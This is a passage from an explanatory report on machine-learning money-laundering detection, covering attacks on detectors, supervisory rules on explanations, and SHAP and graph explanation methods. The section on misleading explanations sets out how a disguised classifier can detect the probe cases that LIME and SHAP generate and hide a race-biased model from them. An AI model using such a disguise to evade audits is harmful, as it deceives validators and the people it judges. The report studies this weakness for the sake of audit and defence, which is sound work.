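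The tests leave out other things that real launderers can do. Heijmans and colleagues' attacker can't change amounts, replace the sender or open new accounts, but employees at TD Bank opened accounts for launderers in return for bribes. New accounts could greatly help launderers avoid detection. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) found that simulated groups could mislead graph-based detectors of fake reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud by adding new members to a network to hide existing ones. Heijmans and colleagues suggest that later work include new accounts and changed amounts, and warn that training a model against rerouting may not protect it from changes to the payments themselves.

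Models may also have an advantage in simulations that they lack at a bank, because a simulator labels every payment correctly, while a bank's labels omit much of the laundering that its old rules missed. Launderers who use methods that those rules missed don't have to adapt. Benchmarks can also reward a model for learning the wrong thing. *Who Sent It or How It Moved?* (2026) found that published scores on Elliptic2, a cryptocurrency dataset, mostly reflected information about the sender. A model that relied on this information would look robust in any test that never changed the sender, but a launderer could weaken the model by using a new account.

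Few simulations include launderers who learn during the simulation. Borrajo and colleagues built an early simulator to challenge a detector with unfamiliar laundering behaviour, but they tested the detector on only 20 simulated histories. Östman and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated criminals in AMLGENTEX don't learn from being detected. A single round of attack and defence also can't show what launderers would try after a bank introduced adversarial training.

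The percentages in these studies are therefore poor estimates of how much laundering a bank would miss. They are more useful for comparing models and defences under the same conditions. If a small and feasible change badly damages a model's performance, the bank has good reason to fix the model, even if no launderer has used that change yet. Passing the test shows only that the model resists the changes that were tested. Adversarial training with realistic limits looks worth trying because it reduced accuracy only slightly on AMLWorld, though the defence was tested against essentially the same attack used in training.

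A bank could learn more by adapting Zaro's method to its own records. It could train the model without any known cases of one kind of laundering, such as the use of money mules, and then count how many of those cases the model flags. This would show how well the model detects a kind of laundering it wasn't trained on, though only for kinds that someone has already caught.

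## What supervisors require banks to explain

Banks that use machine learning to detect laundering must explain the model to the people who check whether it works, their suspicions to the authorities, and some of their decisions to customers. Debates about explainable AI often treat these three demands as one, although they differ in audience and legal force.

If the model flags the schoolteacher who received $60,000, an examiner would want to know why it gives high scores to customers like her and what kinds of laundering it tends to miss. The analyst who opens her alert needs to know what is unusual about her account. If the bank closes the account, she will want to know why, and the bank may not be allowed to tell her everything.

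| | The model | The alert | The decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the explanation | The bank's own validators, auditors and examiners | The analyst, then the authorities if the bank files a report | The customer |
| Legal force in the United States | Non-binding guidance, alongside a binding duty to run a programme against laundering | Binding for the reasons given in a suspicious activity report (SAR) | No general federal right to an explanation when a bank closes an account |
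| Legal force in the EU from July 2027 | Binding duty to monitor customers, with guidelines on how to explain the tools | Binding duty to record each assessment of a suspicion | Binding right to an explanation, except in relation to a report |

### Explaining the model to American examiners

On 17 April 2026 the three main American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management, SR 11-7, which covered how banks validate, document and monitor their models. A separate statement from 2021 dealt with its use for anti-laundering systems. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), has no special provisions on laundering, but its general definition of a model covers boosted trees, anomaly detectors and graph networks.

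Under SR 26-2, validators assess whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep checking whether it still works as customers and conditions change. Explanation belongs mainly to the first of these tasks. The regulators accept that studying a model's theoretical construction may be impractical for some models, and suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. A bank could therefore document which features drive its model's scores, or compare its alerts with those of a simpler model, but the guidance does not require a reason for every alert.

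Checking a model's predictions against outcomes works much better for loans than for laundering, because a lender eventually finds out who repaid, while a bank seldom finds out who laundered money. Examiners therefore have more reason to ask how a laundering model works than how a loan model does.

SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent of its developers, and have enough standing to get it changed. TD Bank illustrates why the last condition matters. Its own staff called the bank an easy target for launderers, but the weaknesses they saw remained for years.

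The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Under a footnote, they may still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner therefore can't fault a bank simply for leaving out interpretability measures, but can act if poor management of its model puts the bank in breach of the Bank Secrecy Act. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They generally regard models that help a bank meet legal requirements as riskier than others, so a large bank's laundering-detection model would normally deserve close scrutiny.

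The guidance excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, such as an alert on every cash deposit above a round number. A rule whose threshold came from a statistical analysis might still count as a model. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps. The regulators consider both too new and fast-changing to cover, and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

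When a bank replaces a fixed rule with a boosted-tree model, the new software therefore falls under the guidance although the old rule did not, even if the rule was worse. Fixed rules can fail badly, as several did at TD Bank. They are still subject to other duties, including the American legal requirement that a bank's anti-laundering programme be independently tested.

### FinCEN's plan to judge programmes by results

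Ten days before SR 26-2 came out, FinCEN proposed a broader change to American supervision. *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) separates the design of a bank's programme from its operation. A bank would "establish" a programme by assessing its risks, setting up controls, independent testing and staff training, and appointing a responsible officer. It would "maintain" the programme by carrying it out in all material respects. If a bank had designed its programme properly, only a significant or systemic failure to carry it out could lead to enforcement or a major supervisory action. Bank regulators acting on authority delegated by FinCEN would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking such an action.

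The proposal responds to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint about supervisors' "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". FinCEN also shares the industry's concern that model risk management may be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted" for detecting illicit finance. It took no part in issuing the guidance on model risk management, and it now wants to work with the bank regulators on the problem. But the comments that prompted its concern responded to a 2021 request, when the older and more detailed guidance was in force. SR 26-2 may already have addressed part of that concern.

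Under the proposal, a bank would face no added risk of enforcement solely for experimenting responsibly with new technology. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the agency's director would also consider whether a bank uses tools, such as AI, that show its programme is effective. To get credit for an AI system, a bank would need evidence that it works, and some of that evidence would probably come from the validation that banks find burdensome.

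FinCEN also wants independent testers to use objective criteria and not replace the bank's judgement with their own. This could protect a bank from a tester who distrusts any model more complex than a simple rule. It could also make it harder for a tester to object to a model that meets its documented criteria but seems to miss an obvious risk.

Some failures would remain serious under any reading. FinCEN's examples include monitoring systems that miss material volumes or types of transactions, as TD Bank's did when it failed to check 92% of its transactions. FinCEN also warns against "paper programs" that formally meet the requirements but don't detect laundering.

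These changes are not yet law. The consultancy K2 Integrity (2026) describes a parallel proposal from the OCC and two other regulators. The Federal Reserve did not join the April proposals but published a similar one on 7 July. Morrison Foerster still described all of them as proposals on 26 October 2026. According to K2 Integrity, FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after its final version, so a final rule issued in December 2026 would not apply until December 2027. FinCEN issued another proposal in November, but it concerns how banks identify the owners of companies (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026) and would not change transaction monitoring.

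### What European supervisors would ask about the model

The EU is moving towards requiring explanations more explicitly. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027 and requires banks to monitor their customers' transactions. The EU's new Authority for Anti-Money Laundering (AMLA) must issue guidelines on how to do this, and it published a draft on 3 June 2026.

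AMLA's draft guidelines, summarised in CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026), would require monitoring to be explainable, documented, regularly tested and proportionate to the bank's size and risks. These requirements would cover manual checks as well as software, so a bank couldn't avoid them by keeping its old rules. A bank that uses AI would have to be able to explain the tool's role, functioning and outputs to the authorities. It would also need a documented process for validating any material change to its monitoring logic or methods and for moving to the new system.

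AMLA would judge a bank's technology by whether it helps the bank notice relevant risks and escalate them promptly, and would give no credit for advanced technology alone. FinCEN sounds more enthusiastic about AI, but it too would expect evidence of effectiveness. The clearer difference is that AMLA names explanation as a duty for the bank, while American regulators list interpretability as one option for validators.

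The consultation closed on 3 September 2026, and AMLA planned to publish the final guidelines in the last quarter of the year. Guidelines don't have the same force as the regulation, but a supervisor can use them when deciding whether a bank has met its binding duty to monitor. A bank that ignores them would therefore need a good reason.

### Explaining an alert and a closed case

The narrative in an American SAR must explain why the customer's behaviour looked suspicious, but it need not explain how the software calculated its score. An analyst who found independent grounds for suspicion could therefore write a good report on the teacher without knowing why the model flagged her.

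This makes the legal demand easier to meet than it sounds, but it also means that a sound SAR narrative doesn't prove that anyone understands the model. Suppose a model flags a customer because she shares a telephone number with a known money mule, but the analyst reports her for rapid transfers abroad. The report may be accurate and useful, but an examiner could not tell from it what the model had learned. AMLA's draft comes closer to requiring banks to explain why their software flagged a customer, because they would have to explain their tools' outputs, which presumably include individual alerts.

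Reasons also matter when a bank closes an alert, because wrongly closing one lets a launderer continue. Article 77 of the EU regulation requires a bank to record every assessment of a suspicion, whether or not it leads to a report, including the information and circumstances the bank considered. The bank must keep this record unredacted, generally for five years after the customer relationship ends. In the US, the FFIEC manual encourages banks to document a decision not to file a SAR, but regulators said in October 2025 guidance that they neither require nor expect this under the Bank Secrecy Act.

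The EU duty is less clear when software closes the alert. AMLA's draft would allow automatic closure only if automated analysis finds nothing suspicious or unusual and no other material sign of risk. Alerts are usually raised because something looked unusual, so the bank would have to explain why a second system's result should override the first's. Recording that the alert scored 0.04 would hardly be enough unless the bank could also explain what a low score means.

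Banks do not have to explain why their software raised no alert about a given customer, and writing reasons for each of the roughly 979,000 customers not flagged at the illustrative bank would be pointless. A supervisor who wants to know why the bank missed a particular kind of laundering has to ask about the model instead, including which transactions it covers and which past cases it learned from.

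The regulation also affects alerts that depend on data from several banks. Under Article 75, banks can form partnerships to share information, which could reveal schemes that no single bank can see. They may share information generated by AI only if the process had adequate human oversight. The receiving bank must make its own assessment before it acts against a customer, so it couldn't close the teacher's account based only on another bank's score.

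### Explaining a decision to the customer

American federal law gives customers no general right to know why a bank closed their account. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but that requirement doesn't cover closing a deposit account. The September 2026 joint statement on SAR confidentiality encourages banks to tell customers more, but doesn't oblige them to.

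Article 76 of the EU regulation goes further. If a bank uses an automated process or an AI system to help decide about a customer, the customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. A person must also be meaningfully involved in any decision to refuse or end the relationship, refuse a one-off transaction, or change how closely the bank checks the customer. The bank may use only data obtained under the regulation's rules on customer due diligence, the checks on who customers are and how they behave.

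These protections mainly address the risk that a bank wrongly acts against someone. Suppose the illustrative bank's software closes 12,000 of its 20,680 alerts without human review, and the bank later uses automated scores to close 500 accounts. Article 76 requires a person to take part in the 500 account closures. It doesn't appear to require the same for the 12,000 closed alerts, some of which may concern launderers. Only AMLA's draft guidelines deal with the risk of wrongly closing an alert, which harms the public rather than the customer.

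The right to an explanation does not cover anything "in relation to a report" of suspicion. Article 73 separately forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has filed or will file a report, that it has assessed the customer's transactions for suspicion, or that an analysis of possible laundering is or may be under way. The teacher's bank could tell her that it closed her account because she failed to send documents about her inheritance, but it could tell her much less if it closed the account because of a suspicion that it also reported.

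How well the right protects customers therefore depends on how supervisors and courts read the exception. The illustrative bank closes every account that its analysts report, including 400 that belong to innocent customers. On a broad reading, the exception could cover all 400. On a narrow reading, the bank could keep each report secret but would still have to explain the closure, using facts that don't reveal the report. The narrow reading protects customers better, but it is harder to comply with when the report and the closure rest on the same facts.

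Customers also have rights under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) describes a €492,000 fine on a company that rejected people by algorithm, without human oversight, and then failed to explain the reasons properly. The case didn't concern laundering, but it shows that a data protection authority will punish a company for a poor explanation. Article 76 is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because a customer can ask for an explanation even when a person took part in the decision.

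In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to know, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles the company had applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might tell her how different personal data would have changed the result.

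That advice suits credit scoring, where an applicant who learns that she needs a longer payment history can build one. It works poorly for laundering detection, because a bank that told customers a smaller transfer would not have triggered a restriction would be showing launderers how to avoid one. This is the strongest reason for treating explanations to customers separately from those to supervisors, who would not use them to evade detection.

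### Why the AI Act mostly leaves monitoring alone

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is one possible source of duties to explain models that detect money laundering. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the Act imposes binding rules, whereas other authorities have mostly relied on ethical guidelines and recommendations. Its strictest requirements for permitted uses apply to systems classed as high-risk, mainly those on a list of sensitive uses.

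The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems does not include banks' monitoring for money laundering. The list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. It also covers some systems used by or on behalf of law enforcement, but a bank that checks transactions to meet its own legal duty would not normally fall into that category. One of the Act's recitals also excludes from that category the administrative analysis that financial intelligence units carry out under anti-money-laundering law.

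The Act's high-risk requirements, including its separate right to an explanation, therefore generally do not apply to models that detect laundering. They could apply if a bank used the same score for another purpose, such as refusing loans. For ordinary monitoring, the anti-laundering regulation and the GDPR matter much more.

### Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong

The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, Britain's main guidance on models, covers a broader range of software than the American text. It has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA treats explainability as one factor in judging a model's complexity, which helps determine how closely the bank should scrutinise the model. It also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based systems that materially affect decisions, even if these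 don't count as models. A British bank therefore has less to gain than an American one from keeping a complicated set of rules outside its model inventory.

British customers have also gained a stronger right to an explanation when their accounts are closed. For contracts made from 28 April 2026, payment providers must generally give 90 days' notice before closing an account and explain the decision specifically enough for the customer to understand it. Exceptions apply where serious crime is suspected, and a provider need not give an explanation that would be unlawful. As in the EU, customers whom a bank wrongly suspects are among those most likely to fall under the exceptions.

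In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published non-binding principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the use of AI. It encouraged firms to explain decisions to customers on request, but warned that too much transparency could help people manipulate a model. In November 2025 it proposed fuller guidelines on managing AI risks.

Hong Kong's monetary authority expects banks to be able to explain their AI and also presses them to adopt it. In its 2019 principles, it asks banks to ensure that their AI applications are suitably explainable. In September 2024 it told banks to study whether they could use AI to monitor suspicious activity, and to submit a plan by the end of March 2025. A bank there might therefore have to explain how its model works or, if it doesn't use machine learning, why not.

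### The bunq judgment

A Dutch case tested how far a supervisor can dictate a bank's methods. The online bank bunq relied largely on a general description of how people used its accounts, and on data analysis to check whether a customer's later behaviour fitted that description. It did not ask each new customer in detail what the account was for. The Dutch central bank, DNB, decided that this approach broke the country's anti-money-laundering act.

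In October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled for bunq on this central point. The act sets out what customer checks must achieve but leaves banks considerable freedom in how to achieve it. DNB therefore had to show that bunq's method fell short of the legal standard, and the tribunal found that it had not. DNB won on some other points, including bunq's checks on where politically exposed customers, such as senior officials, got their money.

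After the ruling, a supervisor could no longer reject a data-driven method merely because it differed from the usual questionnaire, so commentators are partly right when they present the case as a victory for AI, as they often do. But the dispute was mainly about customer checks, and the tribunal did not decide that a bank may use a model it cannot explain. The ruling also did not excuse banks from following up on warning signs. In 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for failing to investigate signs of possible laundering properly in 2021 and early 2022.

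The judgment matters beyond this case because it concerns whether the bank or the supervisor bears the burden of proof. If the supervisor must show that a method fails, a bank with an opaque model has an advantage, because outsiders will struggle to find the evidence. AMLA's draft would reduce this advantage by requiring the bank to demonstrate and explain how its tools work. Banks could still choose their methods, but they would have to do more to defend their choices.

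### Whether the demands are justified

The case for explaining decisions to customers rests partly on due process, the idea that people should be able to understand and contest decisions that seriously affect them. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that human decision-makers are fallible and sometimes unfair, and that society limits the damage by holding them to standards. According to the article, the GDPR and the AI Act apply similar standards to automated decisions. These include accuracy and non-discrimination in the results, and transparency, consistency and human oversight in how a firm reaches them.

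Giving customers a reason also has a practical benefit, because they can then correct the bank's mistakes. The bank may not know that the teacher's aunt has died. If it tells her that it restricted her account because it couldn't establish where the $60,000 came from, she can send the probate papers. Without a reason, she wouldn't know what to send. The bank would still have to check the papers, since a launderer could send forged ones.

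Supervisors' main argument for requiring explanations is accountability. The law makes the bank responsible for its monitoring, and a bank that can't explain its model can't show it has met that responsibility. Having to explain a system can also expose errors before they do harm. At TD Bank, anyone justifying the alert threshold on Zelle payments would have had to compare it with Zelle's own limit, and would have found that customers could hardly ever reach the threshold. That would have helped only if someone at the bank had then been willing to pay for a fix.

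Banks and their allies object more to what examiners do with explanations than to having to provide them. The securities industry association SIFMA (2024), commenting on an earlier FinCEN proposal, asked that firms be free to experiment in good faith "without fear of negative regulatory or examination consequences" if an innovation disappoints. In this view, a bank that tries a new model risks questions it would never face about an old rule, even if the model catches more launderers. Paperwork also takes time that specialists could have spent improving detection.

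Some politicians add that criminals face no such delays. In a June letter reported in Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026), Republican members of Congress French Hill and Warren Davidson argued that launderers and scammers are adopting the latest tools and that banks must be "empowered to respond". There is still little evidence that launderers use such tools against monitoring software, and the argument would be stronger with more.

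The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. It makes little sense to ask harder questions about a well-tested model than about a crude rule that catches less, just because the model uses statistics. But this is a reason to hold both to the same standard, as AMLA's draft would require and British guidance partly does, rather than to stop questioning the model.

FinCEN's preference for judging banks by results is also attractive in principle, since customers and the police gain nothing from a well-documented system that misses most laundering. But nobody can observe how much laundering a bank misses. The illustrative bank could lose half its recall with hardly any change in its alerts, and a supervisor who had stopped examining how the model works might not notice. Until banks find an affordable way to measure what they miss, examiners will need some explanation of how the model works,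 although they could reasonably ask for less paperwork and more testing.

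## How alerts are explained, and whether the explanations are right

When a fixed rule raises an alert, the rule is the explanation. If the rule flags customers who deposit more than €10,000 in cash, an analyst knows that a flagged customer did so. Boosted trees and graph networks combine too many facts for an analyst to see why they flagged an account. A bank that uses them needs a separate method to work out which facts produced a score, and this post-hoc explanation can be wrong even when the alert is justified.

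### Models that people can read

Some models avoid the problem because people can read them directly. A scorecard gives points for each warning sign and adds them up. For example, an account might get 20 points for being new and 35 for passing on most of its incoming money within two days, with an alert at 50 points. An additive model works in the same way but replaces the fixed points with a curve for each feature:

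F(x) = σ(β₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d))

Here β₀ is a starting value, g₁ is the curve for the first feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. An analyst can look up exactly how much each feature added to the total.

An exact explanation can still be hard to understand. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) criticises researchers for assuming that a model is interpretable just because it belongs to a certain family. Few people could take in a scorecard with 280 features. Simple models may also detect less laundering, which gives banks a reason to use a complex model and explain it afterwards.

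### How SHAP divides up a score

The most widely used post-hoc method is SHAP, which divides a model's score among its features. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out what a group has earned together. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and d is the number of features. v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S have this customer's values and the rest have typical ones. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i is added to S. The first bracket weights that change by the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

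Suppose a model uses two features, unusual cash deposits and payments to new counterparties. It gives a score of 0.02 with neither feature, 0.10 with unusual cash alone, 0.06 with new counterparties alone and 0.40 with both. The features can be added in two orders.

| Order | Added by unusual cash | Added by new counterparties |
|---|---|---|
| Cash first | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
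| Counterparties first | 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34 | 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The contributions sum to 0.38, the difference between the customer's score of 0.40 and the starting score of 0.02. Cash alone adds 0.08 and new counterparties alone add 0.04. The other 0.26, more than two-thirds of the total, appears only when both are present, and SHAP splits it equally between them. An analyst who saw only the contributions might therefore conclude that each fact was suspicious by itself.

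This can mislead an analyst who finds an innocent explanation for one of the facts. If the customer runs a market stall, the cash may be normal. Subtracting its contribution suggests a remaining score of 0.19, but the model would give 0.06 without the cash. A different model, with scores of 0.23 for cash alone and 0.19 for new counterparties alone, would produce the same SHAP contributions, so the analyst can't tell from them which model the bank is using.

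Some versions of SHAP report the effects of pairs of features separately, but a model with 280 features has 39,060 of them. An additive model has no hidden combinations, but it might miss this one. If it matched the first three scores, it would give a customer with both features only 0.26, unless its designers added a term for the pair.

Calculating Shapley values directly also takes too long when there are many features, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. A version called TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to get exact values quickly. Zhang and colleagues apply it to OCBC's money-mule model and select the ten largest of 280 contributions, and a language model turns these ten into a written explanation. Another bank, described in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), uses SHAP to show its investigators the most important features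 behind each alert.

The contributions also depend on what counts as a typical value. The $60,000 that arrived in the schoolteacher's account would be extraordinary income for most customers, but less so for people who have recently inherited. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of filling in the missing values. One sets them all to zero, another draws them from the whole customer base, and a third draws them from similar customers. Drawing from the whole customer base can create impossible cases, such as an account that sends out millions but has never received any money. Drawing from similar customers avoids most of these, but it can credit a feature that the model hardly uses when that feature tends to accompany one that the model does use.

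SHAP is also limited when laundering depends on how money moves between accounts. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) slightly overstates this limitation when it argues that SHAP is fundamentally unable to represent such patterns because it gives each feature a separate contribution. If a model has a feature such as the number of a customer's contacts whom the bank has already reported, SHAP can show how much it contributed to the alert. But the analyst would see only the number, and would still have to find the contacts and trace the money.

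### Counterfactuals and parts of the payment network

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. Suppose the two-feature model raises an alert at 0.20. The customer would not have triggered an alert if the counterparties had been familiar (0.10) or if the cash had been normal (0.06). Together, these statements show that the alert depends on the combination of the two features, which SHAP did not show. A model with hundreds of features has many possible counterfactuals, so the software has to choose which to show. Some are useless, such as a different account-opening date. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) links counterfactuals to customers' rights under the GDPR, but they are safer to give to analysts than to customers, some of whom may be launderers.

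An explanation of a graph network's prediction can pick out the payments that influenced it. *Interpreting Graph Inference with Skyline Explanations* (2025) distinguishes factual explanations, in which the selected part of the payment network is enough by itself to produce the same prediction, from counterfactual ones, in which removing that part changes the prediction. GNNExplainer, a well-known method, gives every nearby payment a weight and adjusts the weights to find the payments that best preserve the model's prediction.

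Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, tested GNNExplainer on IBM's simulated AMLWorld data, which record the laundering scheme that each illicit payment belongs to. For each of 35 illicit payments, they compared the payments that GNNExplainer selected with the rest of the scheme. They measured overlap as the number of payments in both groups divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 21.4%, compared with 10.5% for a method that needs less computation because it reads off the network's internal weights, and 1.0% for a random selection. If each group contained ten payments, an overlap of 21.4% would mean that three or four were in both.

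Overlap was 35% for fan-in schemes but 8% for gather-scatter schemes, in which one account collects money from many others and then sends it out to many. It was 4% for layered schemes called stacks, mainly because three-quarters of the other payments were too far away for the method to consider. An analyst who relied on these explanations would usually see some of the scheme, along with many unrelated payments.

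### How to check an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. Shahbazi and colleagues say their test measures faithfulness, but it compares the explanations with the laundering scheme, not with the model's calculation. If the model flagged a payment because of its format and ignored the rest of the scheme, a faithful explanation would have an overlap of zero. Their results suggest that overlap depends on the model, since the same method averaged only about 12% on the weakest of their three graph networks, which may have made less use of the schemes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that the correct explanation is rarely known outside simulations.

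Researchers therefore test faithfulness by experimenting on the model. In a deletion test, they replace features with neutral values, starting with the highest-ranked in the explanation, and record how quickly the prediction changes. If the explanation is faithful, the first few deletions should have a large effect. An insertion test starts with neutral values and restores the features in the same order. For a payment network, the equivalent is to remove the payments selected in the explanation, which should change the prediction, and then to keep only those payments, which should preserve it. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) uses both tests.

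In the two-feature case, deleting cash first reduces the score from 0.40 to 0.06, while deleting new counterparties first reduces it only to 0.10. SHAP's ranking therefore passes the deletion test, even though its contributions don't show that the score depends on the two features in combination. Deletion tests rely on the same kind of artificial customers as SHAP, so they can share its errors.

Stability means that similar cases receive similar explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measure it by changing a case slightly and comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the score:

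sensitivity = ‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖ / ( |F(x + ε) − F(x)| + δ )

Here ε is the small change to the case, φ is the list of contributions and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high value means that two nearly identical customers with nearly the same score could receive quite different reasons. A low value doesn't make a method useful, because a method that gave every customer the same reasons would be perfectly stable. None of the eight versions of SHAP did best on every measure, and the version with the best insertion result was the least stable.

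Explanations of the same model often disagree. Jesus and colleagues compared the six most important features according to SHAP with the six according to TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models. On average, only 53% of the features matched. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) ranked the features of one fraud model using two versions of SHAP, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When two explanations disagree like this, either the methods define importance differently, in which case the analyst needs to know which definition the bank chose, or at least one explanation is a poor guide to the order in which the model's features mattered.

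Routine data preparation can also change an explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) examines models that predict people's income and health insurance. For one person, age was the most important feature when SHAP used exact ages but only the fifth most important when ages were grouped into 12 ranges, even though the model was the same. In some cases age moved by as many as 20 places, and merging certain racial categories reduced the importance of race almost to zero. Similarly, a bank that grouped countries into broad regions might make its model seem to rely less on where customers send money, which would hide the unequal treatment of non-native customers that the Dutch Banking Association worries about.

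### Models built to give misleading explanations

A dishonest developer could exploit these weaknesses. The best-known demonstration is by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, has the model score them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP also uses altered cases. Many of these look unlike any real person, so a second model can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues used this to build a disguised model:

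e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is a biased model and ψ is a harmless one. The disguised model uses f for real people and ψ for most of the cases that LIME or SHAP creates to test it.

In one experiment, the biased model f classified American defendants as likely to reoffend based only on race. After the disguise, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test, and SHAP did so for 84% of them. When ψ used two irrelevant features, the disguise removed race from first place in SHAP's ranking for only 67% of defendants. The disguise also changed some decisions, and the version designed to fool SHAP agreed with f for only 91% of defendants. On a dataset about crime in American communities, agreement with the biased model was 75%.

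Later work has confirmed the weakness without fully fixing it. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on defendants and got nearly identical results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME and SHAP values, which was harder to fool than either method alone. But they tested this combination only against disguises designed for LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a disguise designed for the combination. Hwang and colleagues showed that a developer may not need to disguise the model at all, because deliberately chosen age ranges could make age look less important with little effect on the predictions.

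None of these studies involved a bank hiding what its monitoring model does. A bank's validators and examiners are also better placed than the outsiders Slack and colleagues had in mind, who could only submit cases and see the results. Someone with access to the code could find the second model. The code would be less help in spotting deliberately chosen age ranges or country groups, because the choice might look like ordinary data preparation. A validator could check by also running SHAP on the original values.

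### What monitoring staff want explained

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) studied what explanations the staff of one European bank needed. It draws on 23 interviews, conducted between August 2020 and August 2021, with developers, validators, investigators and the coordinators who distribute alerts. The bank ran transactions through 70 to 100 sets of rules. A random forest then scored some of the simpler alerts from 1 to 100, and the bank tried two ways of using the score.

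In the first, the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators' workload by about 20%. Investigators never saw these alerts and had little need to understand the model, although some were curious. Auditors and supervisors needed an explanation, as did investigators who had to reopen an alert as part of a larger case. When a person closed an alert, they wrote down why, but the model gave only a score. One of the bank's data scientists said the team might be unable to explain fully why the model had closed some alerts and left others open.

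In the second arrangement, the model closed no alerts, and investigators saw its score when they reviewed an alert. One investigator said that the priority label "influences me quite a bit". A coordinator did not know what a low score meant, and another worried that investigators would waste time working out why a score was high. Gerlings and Constantiou suggest either hiding the score from investigators or adding an explanation in terms they already use, such as the customer's usual behaviour. The interviews show that the score could bias investigators, but they can't show whether an explanation would reduce or strengthen the bias.

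### Experiments with fraud analysts

The closest experimental evidence comes from payment fraud, where investigators usually learn whether a transaction was fraudulent. Jesus and colleagues asked three professional analysts to review an online retailer's transactions that were hard for the fraud model to classify. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. The explanation listed six features and came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. The first two stages used 200 transactions each, and the third used 300 for each type of explanation. Half of the transactions were fraudulent, a far higher share than the analysts would normally see.

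Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They used the real fraud rate of 15%, showed 500 transactions under each condition, and let the analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. They also measured the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions, because approving a fraud costs more than rejecting an honest customer. To test whether the content of an explanation mattered, they added one condition in which the explanations showed randomly chosen features and another in which they showed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction time.

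| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
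| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
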